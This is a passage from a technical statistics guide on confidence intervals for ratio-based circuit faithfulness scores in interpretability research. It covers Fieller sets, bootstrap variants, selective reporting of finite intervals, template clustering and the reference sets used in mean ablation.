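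Suppose a method always returns a finite interval, and we apply it to data in which both true averages are zero. Because every interval is finite, some number L is large enough that 99% of the intervals lie entirely between −L and L. Suppose instead that the true ratio is 2L, but E[x] is so small that both E[x] and E[y] = 2L·E[x] are negligible compared with their standard errors. The samples will look almost exactly as before, so about 99% of the intervals will still lie between −L and L and miss the true ratio.

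More prompts reduce the standard errors, but the argument still applies with a smaller E[x]. Hwang and Liu (1992) state in *Existence and nonexistence theorems of finite diameter sequential confidence regions* that, for related regression models, the minimum coverage is zero at any fixed sample size, however large.

Dufour (1997) extends the theorem to a wider range of models in *Some Impossibility Theorems in Econometrics*. When both true averages are zero or close to it, a valid 95% set must be infinite in about 95% of samples or more. Corrected standard errors, more accurate approximations and bootstrapping can't solve this problem if they always return finite intervals. Some bootstrap versions of Fieller's test can return infinite sets, so the theorem doesn't rule them out. Dufour also covers quantities with a limited range. Even if a researcher knew that a circuit's true ratio was between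 0 and 1, a valid 95% set would have to span that whole range in at least 90% of samples when the effects were close enough to zero.

The theorem describes the worst case, which combines a tiny denominator with an enormous ratio. An always-finite method can still do well for moderate ratios. *Penalized Fieller's Confidence Interval for the Ratio of Bivariate Normal Means* (Wang, Xu and colleagues, 2021) proposes one that pushes the estimated denominator away from zero before applying Fieller's test, with a larger push when the denominator is noisier. This adjustment makes the interval finite without adding information about the ratio. In the very weak case, the recommended setting would raise x̄ from 0.3 to about 0.4. In the paper's simulations, coverage held up well even when 40% of ordinary Fieller sets were infinite. But the paper shows that a stronger push narrows the intervals until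 coverage approaches zero.

The theorem no longer applies if a minimum for the true denominator is known from a source other than the current sample. For example, the average logit difference for IOI in GPT-2 small is 3.56 over 100,000 prompts, which rules out a true average near zero, so a new study of the same model and templates can safely use finite intervals. A newly discovered behaviour has no earlier measurements to establish such a minimum.

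Derumigny and colleagues ran simulations in which the true denominator shrank as the sample grew, as can happen when researchers use larger datasets to study ever weaker effects. The delta method's coverage eventually approached 95% if the denominator shrank more slowly than its standard error, stayed too low if it shrank at the same rate, and appeared to fall towards zero if it shrank faster. A team that divides a task into ever narrower subtasks as it generates more prompts could face the same problem.

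### Publishing only the finite intervals

If researchers use Fieller's method but publish a faithfulness score only when the confidence set is finite, the published intervals can have much less than 95% coverage. This is because the infinite sets they leave out usually contain the true ratio, and those that cover the whole line always do.

If only finite intervals are published, nearly all of them can be wrong in the worst case. This happens when the full model's true average effect is almost zero and the circuit's is not, which makes the true ratio ρ very large. The term ρx̄ then dominates ȳ − ρx̄, so testing ρ amounts to testing whether x̄ differs from zero. The Fieller set therefore leaves out the true ratio in almost exactly the samples where x̄ is significant, which are also the samples where the set is finite. About 5% of samples give finite sets, and nearly all of these miss the true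 ratio. The other 95% give infinite sets that contain it, so overall coverage is still 95%.

Tsao (1998) proves in *Conditional coverage probability of confidence intervals in errors-in-variables and related models* that the minimum coverage of finite Fieller sets is zero, as Jerzy Neyman had conjectured, and concludes that using the intervals only when they are finite isn't justifiable.

The loss is usually smaller than this and depends on how often the set is finite. At most 5% of all samples give a set that misses the true ratio, so if a fraction F of samples give finite sets, coverage among those is at least 1 − 0.05/F. In one of Wang, Xu and colleagues' simulation settings, with 40 observations and a denominator whose standard deviation was 2.5 times its mean, 30.6% of the sets were infinite, so coverage among the rest was at least about 93%. If the true averages equalled the estimates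 in the very weak case, about 32% of samples would give finite sets, with coverage of at least 85%. The bound drops to 50% when F is 0.1.

The same selection occurs if researchers drop circuits or tasks from a comparison when the average effect isn't significant. Software that marks a score as invalid when the denominator is too small can also cause this selection, unless the published results include the invalid cases. Keeping these cases in the table, with their unbounded confidence sets, preserves the 95% coverage of the full collection.

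### Guarantees at a fixed sample size

Fieller's method and the delta method both rely on averages being approximately normal. Derumigny and colleagues also studied intervals whose coverage is guaranteed at a given number of prompts without this approximation. They assume a known minimum for the true average denominator and a known maximum for the average squares of the numerator and denominator. Even then, they can guarantee coverage only up to a confidence level that depends on the number of prompts.

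Let m be the minimum for the average of x and V the largest variance compatible with the two limits on x. Derumigny and colleagues construct a finite interval for any confidence level below

1 − 2V/(n·m²)

They also prove that no always-finite interval built around the estimated ratio can guarantee a level above

1 − (V/(V + m²))ⁿ

The true cutoff lies somewhere between the two. Using the sample values from the running example for m and V gives:

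| Case | A guarantee is possible below | A guarantee is impossible above |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 99.1% | Almost exactly 100% |
| Weak | 68% | 99.8% |
| Very weak | 11% | 89% |

A guaranteed 95% interval is therefore possible in the strong case and impossible in the very weak case. In the weak case, 95% falls between the two bounds, so the theorems don't show whether such an interval is possible.

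The impossibility comes from extreme data. An average of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 2.0 could describe a behaviour with an effect of exactly zero on 97.8% of prompts and about 13.6 on the rest. A sample of 100 prompts would then have an 11% chance of containing only zeros, which leaves no ratio to calculate. Logit differences rarely look like this, so the 89% limit is too pessimistic for a typical circuit study. A guarantee would be possible at every level if x could never fall below some positive minimum. Dropping prompts with a small or negative x would meet this condition but would also change the estimand.

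The guaranteed intervals are too wide to be useful here. With the sample values for the strong case, the 95% interval would be 0.87 ± 3.05, or −2.2 to 3.9. Derumigny and colleagues instead recommend using the first formula as an index of whether the delta method is reliable. Setting the formula equal to 95% and solving for n gives the minimum number of prompts quoted in the previous section. The index is only a rule of thumb, because researchers have to estimate the true minimum and maximum from the sample.

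The index performed well in tests. In one simulation with a 90% level, it required 4,000 observations, and the delta method's coverage reached 90% at about that sample size. Derumigny and colleagues also applied the index to 204,246 observations from French labour surveys, estimating the proportion of women among people who earned more than a given wage. As that wage rises, fewer people exceed it, so the denominator approaches zero. The index flagged the delta method as unreliable for wages slightly above €20,000 a month, which only 44 people exceeded. The delta intervals began to differ from bootstrap intervals at about the same point.

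For a faithfulness score, the index is most useful as a check on published delta-method intervals. Someone with the data for each prompt can calculate the Fieller set instead, which needs no more information and is unbounded when the denominator is too uncertain.

### Reporting a circuit when the set is infinite

If the Fieller set is the whole line, the researcher should say that the prompts don't restrict the faithfulness ratio at the chosen confidence level, and report the two averages. In the very weak case, the full model's average effect is 0.30 logits, with a 95% interval from −0.09 to 0.69, and the circuit's is 0.24, with an interval from −0.19 to 0.67. The researcher shouldn't present the estimated ratio of 80% as a main result. The infinite set isn't evidence that the circuit is unfaithful, either. The experiment hasn't yet established that the model favours the correct answer on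 these prompts, so there may be no average behaviour for a circuit to reproduce.

If the set has a gap, the researcher should report the range it excludes. When the full model's average effect is 0.3 logits and the circuit's is 1.0, the set excludes every ratio from −7.0 to 1.8, including 1. The circuit therefore doesn't match the full model's average effect, even though the size of the ratio is unknown. The difference between the averages is easier to interpret. The circuit's average is 0.70 logits higher than the model's, with a 95% interval from 0.44 to 0.96.

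Cutting an infinite set down to the range from 0 to 1 wrongly suggests that the data excluded negative scores and scores above 100%. Lowering the confidence level can produce a finite interval. At 80%, the very weak case gives −0.53 to 1.70. But if a researcher lowers the level only when the 95% set is infinite, the stated coverage no longer applies, because the choice of level depends on the result.

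More prompts can solve the problem if the model's average effect is not zero. The table shows how the Fieller set for the very weak case would change with more prompts if the averages, spreads and correlation stayed the same.

| Prompts | 95% Fieller set |
|---|---|
| 100 | Every number |
| 200 | −1.34 to 2.01 |
| 400 | 0.16 to 1.32 |
| 1,780 | 0.57 to 1.01 |

The researcher should choose the new number of prompts in advance. Adding prompts until the confidence set becomes finite is another way of selecting finite intervals, and it can produce one even if the true average effect is zero. The new number should also be well above the 171 prompts at which the set would first become finite, because just past that point the limits are still too far apart to be informative.

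## Bootstrap intervals

The bootstrap estimates sampling variation by resampling the observed prompts, so it needs no formula for the standard error. It treats the sample as a stand-in for the population and uses the score's variation across resamples to approximate its variation across new samples.

### The percentile interval for a ratio of means

Derumigny and colleagues give the simplest version, the percentile bootstrap. For n prompts, it works as follows.

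1. Draw n prompts at random with replacement, keeping each prompt's x and y together. Some prompts will appear several times and others not at all.
2. Average the x values, average the y values, and divide the second average by the first.
3. Repeat the first two steps several thousand times.
4. Sort the resulting ratios. The 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the limits of the 95% interval.

One resample of the four prompts from the earlier covariance example might contain prompts 1, 2, 4 and 4. Its x values add up to 15.0 and its y values to 12.6, so the resampled ratio is 0.84.

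This procedure is closely related to Fieller's. If a resample's x̄ is positive, its ratio ȳ/x̄ is below a candidate value ρ exactly when ȳ − ρx̄ is negative. Counting the resampled ratios below ρ therefore amounts to a one-sided version of Fieller's test. The two methods give nearly the same limits if the averages are roughly normal and the resampled denominators are almost never negative.

The table compares the methods on the running example of 100 prompts. The percentile limits are calculated by treating the resampled averages as normal, with the standard errors and correlation given earlier.

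| Case | Resampled denominators below zero | Delta method | Percentile bootstrap | Fieller set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong | Almost none | 0.780 to 0.953 | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.779 to 0.953 |
| Weak | 0.6% | 0.28 to 1.32 | −0.10 to 1.52 | −0.18 to 1.52 |
| Very weak | 7% | −0.07 to 1.67 | −2.1 to 3.5 | Every number |
| Very weak model, larger circuit effect | 7% | 0.01 to 6.65 | −15 to 23 | Below −7.0 or above 1.8 |

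In the weak case, the percentile interval is much closer to Fieller's than to the delta method's, and it correctly includes zero. Derumigny and colleagues ran simulations with 5,000 datasets per setting and 2,000 resamples per dataset. They found that the bootstrap interval contained the true ratio more often than the delta interval, especially when the denominator was small and there were a few thousand observations. They also proved that the bootstrap interval's coverage approaches the intended level as the sample grows, provided that the true average denominator's distance from zero, measured in standard errors, keeps increasing.

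With few prompts, the percentile interval is too narrow. Resampled averages vary slightly less than they should, by a factor of √((n − 1)/n), and the percentile interval, unlike the t interval, doesn't correct for estimating the spread from a small sample. For an ordinary average, these two effects make the percentile interval about 18% narrower than the t interval with 10 observations and about 2% narrower with 100.

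*Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (Anglin, 2026) found that the percentile bootstrap was among the least accurate interval methods for scores such as recall, the share of relevant texts that a classifier finds, in simulations with samples of 10 to 250. If a classifier finds all 10 relevant texts in a sample, it also scores 100% in every resample, so the interval has zero width.

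### Why each x must stay with its y

Redrawing the x values and the y values separately would destroy their covariance. In the four-prompt example, the x values might then come from prompts 1, 1, 1 and 2, and the y values from prompts 3, 4, 4 and 4. The averages would be 2.25 and 4.05, giving a ratio of 1.80, although no prompt has a ratio above 0.90. If the pairs stay together, every resampled ratio is between 0.80 and 0.90, because it is a weighted average of the prompts' ratios.

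Redrawing prompts separately for the full model and the circuit is appropriate when a study measured them on unrelated sets of prompts. For paired data, it wrongly treats the numerator and denominator as independent.

Another variant is to calculate r = y/x for each prompt, resample the ratios and average each resample. This gives an interval for the mean of ratios, so papers shouldn't use it for a ratio of means.

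To compare two circuits, a researcher can resample the prompts, keeping each prompt's full-model effect and both circuit effects together, and recompute the difference between the two ratios for each resample. This preserves the errors that the two ratios share, which cancel in the difference.

### The bias-corrected and accelerated version

The bias-corrected and accelerated (BCa) interval uses the same resampled ratios but replaces the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles with adjusted ones. DiCiccio and Efron, in *Bootstrap Confidence Intervals*, survey this and related methods, which aim to be far more accurate than the estimate plus or minus a multiple of its standard error. The adjusted percentile is

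Φ(z₀ + (z₀ + z)/(1 − a(z₀ + z)))

where z is −1.96 for the lower limit and 1.96 for the upper. Φ converts a number of standard deviations into the share of a normal distribution below it.

The bias correction, z₀, depends on the share of resampled ratios below the original ratio. If the share is 50%, z₀ is zero. A larger share suggests that the estimate tends to be too low, so the correction moves both limits up.

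The acceleration, a, accounts for a standard error that changes with the true value of the score. Anglin explains that researchers estimate it by leaving out one observation at a time and measuring the skewness of the resulting changes in the score. For a ratio of means, a is approximately the skewness of the residuals d = y − R·x, divided by 6√n. With 100 prompts and a skewness of 1, a is about 0.017.

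Suppose 54% of the resampled ratios are below the original and a is 0.02. Then z₀ is 0.10, and the limits are the 4.5th and 98.8th percentiles.

For a ratio of means, the bias correction is usually small. Ratsimalahelo shows that if the average denominator is k standard errors from zero, the bias is at most 1/k of the ratio's standard error. This bound is 7% in the strong case.

In the very weak case the upper bound is 67%, but BCa would still barely change the interval. If the averages are normally distributed, about 49% of the resampled ratios fall below the original, so the bias correction z₀ is nearly zero. The acceleration a is also nearly zero. A z₀ near zero therefore doesn't show that the denominator is far enough from zero.

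### How one prompt can dominate the mean of ratios

In the five-prompt example, four ratios are between 0.84 and 0.93 and the ratio for prompt 5 is 12, so the mean of ratios in a resample depends almost entirely on how many times prompt 5 appears.

| Copies of prompt 5 | Share of resamples | Mean of ratios |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | About 0.87 |
| 1 | 41% | About 3.1 |
| 2 | 20% | About 5.3 |
| 3 | 5% | About 7.5 |
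| 4 or 5 | 0.7% | About 9.8 or 12 |

The resampled scores form separate clusters, with no scores between 0.94 and 3.07. The percentile interval runs from about 0.85 to 7.55, and its upper limit depends on the probability of drawing prompt 5 three times. BCa moves the upper limit to the next cluster, at about 9.8, because the ratios are highly skewed.

The ratio of means is much more stable than the mean of ratios. In a resample with prompts 1, 2, 3, 5 and 5, the ratio of means rises from 0.91 in the original sample to 0.97, while the mean of ratios is 5.3.

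The clusters remain in larger samples. Suppose one of 1,000 prompts has a ratio of 20,000% and the others average 90%. Each copy of the extreme prompt in a resample adds about 20 percentage points to the score. About 37% of resamples omit it, 37% include it once, 18% twice and 6% three times. The percentile interval therefore runs from roughly 90% to 150%, even if the other ratios hardly vary.

If the researcher had tested only the first four prompts of the five-prompt example, every resampled score would be between 84% and 93%, because the bootstrap draws only from tested prompts. Franz cites theoretical work showing that bootstrap intervals can be wrong when the statistic has no finite variance, as can happen with a mean of ratios.

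### When the resampled denominators change sign

The ratio of means has a similar problem when its denominator is weak. In the very weak case, average x is negative in about 7% of resamples and just above zero in others, which produces huge ratios of both signs.

The percentile interval can be very misleading, as in the last row of the earlier table. That interval, −15 to 23, includes all the ratios that Fieller's test rejects and excludes the largest positive and negative ratios that it accepts. This happens because the percentile method sorts the ratios from lowest to highest, which puts large negative and large positive values at opposite ends even though a tiny change in the denominator can turn one into the other.

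Discarding the resamples with negative denominators doesn't solve this. In the very weak case, it would shrink the interval from [−2.1, 3.5] to about [−1.5, 2.5], even though the data don't rule out a negative average effect.

More resamples don't help either, because they only locate the percentiles more precisely. The share of resamples falling below the true 2.5th percentile has a standard error of about 0.5 percentage points with 1,000 resamples and about 0.16 points with 10,000. Even with a million, 7% of the denominators would still be negative. More prompts would help. If the averages and spreads stayed the same, using 400 prompts instead of 100 would put the average x three standard errors from zero, and only about 0.1% of resampled denominators would be negative.

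Any method that bootstraps the ratio directly and takes percentiles also returns a finite interval, so the Gleser–Hwang theorem applies to it.

### Bootstrapping Fieller's test

Hwang (1995), in *Fieller's Problems and Resampling Techniques*, proposed bootstrapping Fieller's test statistic instead of the ratio. The statistic never divides by the average x, so a resampled denominator near zero does not make it unstable. A two-sided version works as follows.

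1. Calculate the original ratio, R = ȳ/x̄.
2. Redraw the prompts in pairs, and calculate T = (ȳ − R·x̄) divided by its standard error, using the resample's averages and standard error but keeping the original R.
3. Repeat this several thousand times, and find the value q that the absolute value of T stays below in 95% of resamples.
4. Use q in place of 1.96 in Fieller's quadratic, with the averages and standard errors from the original sample.

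If q were 2.1 in the weak case, the interval would widen from [−0.18, 1.52] to [−0.44, 1.66]. If q were above 2.5, the confidence set would be unbounded, because the average x is 2.5 standard errors from zero.

Bootstrap intervals should be more accurate with skewed data. Franz reports that, for non-normal data, coverage error shrinks in proportion to 1/√n with Fieller's method and 1/n with Hwang's bootstrap method.

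Von Luxburg and Franz recommend using a single cut-off q for both tails. Separate cut-offs require solving two quadratic inequalities, and the resulting confidence set can be infinite on only one side, which would imply that the denominator's sign is known when the data don't establish it. Such sets occurred in about 20 of 1,000 simulation runs. Von Luxburg and Franz also warn against using the bootstrapped cut-offs to build an interval around R, as an earlier method did, because that interval is always finite.

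### A geometric bootstrap for heavy tails

Hwang's method with a single q still assumes that the errors in the two averages form an ellipse. Von Luxburg and Franz propose a bootstrap that replaces the ellipse with a rectangle.

1. Bootstrap a 97.5% interval for the average of x.
2. Bootstrap a 97.5% interval for the average of y.
3. Draw the rectangle that the two intervals define, with x on the horizontal axis.
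4. Take the slopes of all lines from the origin that meet the rectangle.

As with Fieller's ellipse, the set is unbounded if the rectangle crosses the vertical axis. The two intervals can be asymmetric, which suits skewed data, but the set is wider than necessary when x and y are correlated.

Von Luxburg and Franz compared both methods with Fieller's in simulations with 20, 100 and 1,000 observations. They used 1,000 runs per setting, 2,000 resamples per run and an intended coverage of 90%.

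| Data | Fieller | Hwang's bootstrap | Geometric bootstrap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both variables normal | Slightly above 90% | Slightly below 90% | Above 90% |
| One variable strongly skewed (exponential) | Slightly above 90% | Slightly below 90% | Above 90% |
| Both variables with infinite variance, tails in opposite directions | Below 20% | Below 20% | At least 70% |

Hwang's method showed no practical advantage on the skewed data because the averages were already close enough to normal for Fieller's method to work. Von Luxburg and Franz therefore recommend Fieller's set over any bootstrap for data with finite variance, partly because its small errors are on the cautious side.

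The geometric method did better on infinite-variance data only when it used a bootstrap that draws fewer observations than the sample contains, such as 10 out of 20. With a standard bootstrap for each average, its coverage fell sharply. Logit differences rarely have such heavy tails, so most circuit studies don't need this method.

### Coverage as the denominator becomes noisier

Franz compared six methods by simulating pairs of normally distributed measurements, with sample sizes of 20 and 500. The simulations varied the standard deviations of the numerator and denominator relative to their means. Both bootstrap methods used 2,000 resamples and BCa adjustments. The main results assume that the numerator and denominator are uncorrelated, but correlations from −0.99 to 0.99 gave essentially the same results.

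| Method | When its coverage was close to 95% |
|---|---|
| Fieller | In every setting |
| Hwang's bootstrap | In every setting |
| Delta method and BCa bootstrap of the ratio | When the average x was typically at least two standard errors from zero |
| "Index" method (an ordinary interval around the mean of ratios) | When the standard deviation of x was less than 1 times its mean for samples of 20, or 0.03 times for samples of 500 |
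| "Zero-variance" method (treating the average x as a known constant) | When x varied less than y, relative to their means |

The index method also reached the right coverage in a narrow band where the standard deviation of x was about equal to its mean, because the method's upward and downward biases cancelled out there. In separate simulations with fewer than 15 pairs, both bootstraps had slightly low coverage.

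Franz examined three settings with 500 pairs more closely, running 40 simulations of each. The true ratio was 1, and the standard deviation of y was 0.1 times its mean. The zero-variance column below comes from an exact calculation for these settings rather than from Franz's simulations.

| Standard deviation of x, relative to its mean | Standard errors between the average x and zero | Fieller, delta method and both bootstraps | Zero-variance coverage | Index method's estimates |
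|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 149 | Close to 95% | 72% | Too high |
| 0.75 | 30 | Close to 95% | 20% | Very noisy |
| 3 | 7.5 | Close to 95% | 5% | Too low |

One of the index method's estimates was 42. In the first setting, the mean of ratios overestimates E[y]/E[x] by about 2.4 percentage points, even though individual denominators are almost never near zero. Based on a series approximation, the index interval would have about 91% coverage with 20 pairs and 21% with 500.

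To see how coverage declines when the average x itself gets close to zero, consider a case in which almost all the sampling error is in the denominator. If the averages are normal, these are the exact coverages of nominal 95% intervals:

| Standard errors between the true average x and zero | Delta method | Percentile bootstrap | Fieller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 95.0% | 95.0% | 95% |
| 6.3 | 94.2% | 95.0% | 95% |
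| 3 | 91.2% | 97.5% | 95% |
| 1.5 | 86.5% | 97.4% | 95% |
| 0.5 | 67.8% | 95.4% | 95% |
| 0.1 | 34.4% | 66.6% | 95% |

The percentile bootstrap has much better coverage than the delta method here, as in Derumigny and colleagues' simulations. But when the denominator is only 0.05 standard errors from zero, its coverage is zero, because fewer than 2.5% of the resampled ratios are as large as the true one. At 1.5 standard errors, coverage is good, but the interval can still be uninformative because it can span most plausible ratios. Franz's results for BCa are a reason not to rely on a standard bootstrap below two standard errors.

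### BCa in a study of chain-of-thought faithfulness

Ye and colleagues used BCa intervals with 10,000 resamples in their study of whether models rely on their written reasoning. Their score is a mean of ratios, each with the model's original preference for the correct answer as its denominator.

DeepSeek and the other two models had much wider intervals for the school mathematics problems than for the logic puzzles.

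| Model | Mathematics problems | Logic puzzles |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 96% (72% to 119%) | 84% (82% to 86%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 97% (69% to 122%) | 21% (18% to 23%) |
| Gemma-2-9B | 61% (52% to 74%) | −52% (−58% to −47%) |

The width therefore probably has more to do with the mathematics dataset or its scoring than with one model. With 10,000 resamples, random error in the percentiles is too small to explain it.

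Each interval describes how the mean ratio would vary across other samples of the same kind, counting only those that the model answers correctly and for which its original preference isn't almost exactly zero. The scaling constant that Ye and colleagues use to compare models adds no uncertainty to the score because it cancels between the numerator and the denominator.

The intervals also depend on whether the researchers resampled questions or corrupted versions of them. Ye and colleagues used 100 questions per task, with up to five corrupted versions of each, but they don't specify which they resampled. All the versions of a question share the same original preference, so one small denominator can produce five extreme ratios. If the five ratios had a correlation of 0.5, treating them as independent would make the standard error too small by a factor of about 1.7. Resampling whole questions,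 with all their versions, would avoid this.

On the bracket-matching task, both scores in the main table fall outside the intervals in the appendix. The main table gives 3.0% for Llama and 9.5% for DeepSeek, while the appendix gives 0.6% for Llama (interval −0.2% to 2.1%) and 8.0% for DeepSeek (interval 5.9% to 9.4%). The two tables must come from different calculations or data, or one of them contains errors.

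### Choosing a method

For a ratio of means, the choice depends mainly on how many standard errors the average full-model effect is from zero. The cut-offs below combine the checks proposed by Franz and by Derumigny and colleagues with Fieller's condition for a finite 95% set.

| x̄ divided by its standard error | Suitable method |
|---|---|
| Above 6.3 | Delta method, percentile or BCa bootstrap, or Fieller; the intervals should nearly agree |
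| 3 to 6.3 | Fieller, or a percentile or BCa bootstrap; use the delta method only if it agrees with Fieller |
| 1.96 to 3 | Fieller or Hwang's bootstrap, reported with the two averages |
| Below 1.96 | The infinite Fieller set, reported with the two averages |

If x̄ is negative, the same cut-offs apply to its absolute value. With fewer than about 15 prompts, Fieller's method with the t distribution is safer than any of the bootstrap methods.

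Using Fieller's method in every case is simpler and avoids choosing a method after seeing the data. If the denominator's true average is 2.5 standard errors from zero, about 31% of samples will put it more than 3 standard errors from zero by chance. These samples overestimate the denominator, so switching to the delta method for them would produce intervals that are too narrow when the estimated ratio is most likely to be too low.

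The rule doesn't apply to a mean of ratios, which can be unstable even when x̄ is hundreds of standard errors from zero.

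## Variation that resampling prompts does not capture

The intervals described so far show how a score would vary if a researcher drew new prompts independently and changed nothing else. In practice, the prompts come from a small number of templates, the replacement activations depend on a second set of prompts, and the researcher uses data to choose the circuit. An interval includes these sources of variation only if its calculation accounts for them.

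### Why prompts from one template count for less

Prompts from one template share their grammar and most of their words, so a circuit that does unusually well on one of them will probably do well on the others. Their residuals, d = y − R·x, are then correlated. We can split each residual into a part a, which is the same for every prompt from that template, and a part e, which is specific to the prompt. The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the residual variance that comes from differences between templates:

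ICC = Var(a) / (Var(a) + Var(e))

With k templates and m prompts from each, there are n = km prompts. The average residual contains k independent values of a but n independent values of e, so its variance is

Var(a)/k + Var(e)/n = (Var(d)/n) · [m·ICC + (1 − ICC)] = (Var(d)/n) · [1 + (m − 1)·ICC]

The last bracket, 1 + (m − 1)·ICC, is the design effect, the factor by which templates inflate the variance. The standard error is multiplied by the square root of this factor.

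Suppose the 100 prompts in the strong case came from 20 templates with 5 prompts each, and the ICC is 0.3. The design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.3 = 2.2, so the standard error rises from 0.044 to 0.065 and the interval widens from 0.78–0.95 to 0.74–0.99. The 100 prompts give about the same precision as 45 independent ones.

| Templates | Prompts per template | Interval if prompts were independent | Interval with the design effect | Coverage of the narrower interval |
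|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5 | 0.78 to 0.95 | 0.74 to 0.99 | 81% |
| 20 | 50 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.76 to 0.97 | 38% |
| 200 | 5 | 0.84 to 0.89 | 0.83 to 0.91 | 81% |

Adding 900 prompts from the same 20 templates barely improves the estimate but makes the uncorrected interval much more misleading. No number of prompts from these templates can provide more information than 20/0.3, or about 67, independent prompts. *Intra-cluster correlation coefficients in adults with diabetes in primary care practices* notes that in the extreme case where all members of a group are identical, measuring more than one of them has no advantage.

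Even a very small ICC matters when the groups are large. *Type I error control for cluster randomized trials* calculates that an ICC of 0.01 multiplies the standard error by 3.3 if each group has 1,000 members. Wang and colleagues' 100,000 IOI prompts came from 15 templates, or about 6,700 prompts per template. With an ICC of 0.01, those 100,000 prompts would give the same precision as about 1,500 independent prompts.

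Correlations of 0.3 occur in tests of language models. Evan Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, calculated standard errors for the accuracy of Anthropic's models on tests with related questions. (This is not the Miller who re-tested the IOI circuit.) One of the tests, MGSM, has 250 mathematics questions, each in ten languages. Allowing for the repeated questions made the standard error 1.88 times as large, which implies an ICC of about 0.28. On DROP, a reading test with several questions per passage, the factor was 3.05. Accuracy isn't a faithfulness ratio, so researchers still need to measure the correlation in their own residuals.

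They can do this without estimating the ICC. Applied to the residuals of a ratio of means, Evan Miller's formula becomes

SE(R) = √(ΣD²) / (n·x̄)

where D is the total of the residuals in one template and the sum runs over all templates. If the residuals within a template tend to have the same sign, the totals are large and so is the standard error. With few templates, it helps to multiply the result by √(k/(k − 1)).

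Clustering also makes the denominator less certain. If the design effect of 2.2 multiplied the variances of both averages and their covariance in the weak case, x̄ would be 1.7 standard errors from zero instead of 2.5. The Fieller set would then include every real number instead of only those from −0.18 to 1.52.

### Resampling whole templates

A bootstrap that redraws individual prompts has the same flaw as the uncorrected formula. To account for variation between templates, a researcher can redraw whole templates with replacement, keep all the prompts from each one drawn, and recompute the ratio.

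This works poorly when there are few templates, because the number of templates now acts as the sample size. For an ordinary average, the percentile interval is about 9% narrower than the t interval with 20 templates, 12% narrower with 15, and 37% narrower with 5. With 20 templates, using a t multiplier of 2.09 instead of 1.96 widens the strong case's interval slightly further, to 0.730–1.003. Because this interval includes 1, we can no longer conclude that the circuit falls short of the full model.

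Cameron, Gelbach and Miller (2007), in *Bootstrap-Based Improvements for Inference with Clustered Errors*, report that standard tests for clustered data can reject true hypotheses too often with 5 to 30 clusters, a range that includes the 15 IOI templates. They resample whole clusters and bootstrap the t statistic instead of the estimate, which reduced rejection rates of 10% to the intended 5%. The equivalent for a faithfulness ratio is to use Hwang's bootstrap of Fieller's test, but resample whole templates and use standard errors that allow for clustering.

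Whether to redraw templates depends on the claim. If the claim covers only sentences that these 20 templates can produce, the templates are fixed and only the names and objects vary, so the researcher should redraw prompts within each template. Differences between templates then no longer add to the error, and the interval in the strong case shrinks to 0.79–0.94. If the claim covers IOI sentences in general, the wider interval applies. Even that interval treats the templates as a random sample of possible phrasings, but researchers usually write templates by hand, and phrasings that nobody thought of may behave differently.

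The order of the names is a simpler case. IOI prompts take the form ABBA or BABA, where A is the correct name and B the repeated one. "When John and Mary went to the store, John bought flowers for" is a BABA prompt. Miller and colleagues found that the circuit scored systematically higher on BABA prompts than on ABBA prompts. These are the only two orders, so resampling them would be meaningless. A pooled score depends on the share of prompts in each order, and reporting a separate score for each order avoids this.

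Templates can differ in their circuits as well as their scores. Wu and colleagues searched for a separate circuit for each of 1,000 prompts from several templates of the same task. They compared circuits using the Jaccard index, which is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. It ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared edges to 1 for identical circuits.

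On subject–verb agreement in GPT-2 small, the templates formed two groups, with circuits that overlapped substantially within each group and hardly at all between groups. In the earlier example where one prompt's circuit reversed the model's preference on another prompt, the two prompts' circuits had a Jaccard index of only 0.13.

Wu and colleagues also tested 12 small models on two coding tasks. Circuits from different templates overlapped only partly, with average Jaccard indices ranging from 0.21 to 0.45. This happened even though most of the models had been trained to have few non-zero weights, which might have forced them to use one circuit for every template.

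If different templates activate different circuits, a circuit found on one set of templates may fail on another, and testing more prompts from the original set would not reveal the failure. Wu and colleagues conclude that a complete circuit for a task may be unattainable because the number of possible templates is practically unlimited. A more modest conclusion is that researchers should report which templates they used to compute a faithfulness score, and that testing a circuit on templates not used to find it is more useful than testing it on additional names.

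### The reference set for mean ablation

The averages used in mean ablation come from a reference set of prompts, so the score also depends on which prompts the researcher drew for that set. According to Miller and colleagues, Wang and colleagues used only about seven reference prompts per template. The score rose steadily as Miller and colleagues enlarged the reference set.

A likely reason is that an average over a few prompts still contains traces of the particular names in them. With seven prompts, each contributes a seventh of the average, so its names can push the model towards an irrelevant answer. Averaging over more prompts dilutes these traces.

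Every test prompt with the same template uses the same averages, so errors in those averages don't cancel as the number of test prompts grows. Suppose changing only the reference set would give the ratio in the strong case a standard deviation of 0.03. Combining this with the standard error of 0.044 from the test prompts gives a total standard error of 0.053. With 10,000 test prompts, the usual formula would give a standard error of 0.004, but the true value would still be about 0.03.

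A researcher can include this variation by drawing several reference sets of the same size, recomputing the averages and running the ablated model again with each. Fresh sets are better than bootstrapped ones because a resample of seven prompts contains fewer than five different ones on average, so its averages are noisier than the originals, which seems to lower the score. Templates can easily generate new prompts, but running the model again takes computing time.

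Drawing new reference sets of seven shows how much the score varies at that size, but not how far the score is from its value with precise averages. It is simpler to enlarge the reference set until the score stops changing, and to report the set's size.

Resample ablation instead takes each replacement from a single prompt. If every test prompt has its own randomly chosen replacement, the choice adds variation to each y separately, and an ordinary interval already includes it. Researchers who run each test prompt with several replacements should average each prompt's runs before calculating the standard error, since counting three runs on each of 100 prompts as 300 independent measurements would repeat the mistake made with templates.

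### When the ablation changes the question

Miller and colleagues also changed the ablation itself, with these effects on the IOI circuit's score:

| Change | Effect on the score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole attention heads | Substantially higher |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation, on heads | Lower (p = 0.00001) |
| Use resample instead of mean ablation, on edges | Lower, but not significantly |
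| Ablate at every token position instead of only those the circuit specifies | Consistently lower |

A confidence interval can't include these differences, because they aren't sampling error. With unlimited test and reference prompts, the sampling error would disappear, but ablating heads and ablating edges would still give different scores because they have different estimands. For example, when a researcher ablates only heads, a head inside the circuit still receives signals from other circuit heads through connections that the circuit leaves out. Ablating edges blocks those signals.

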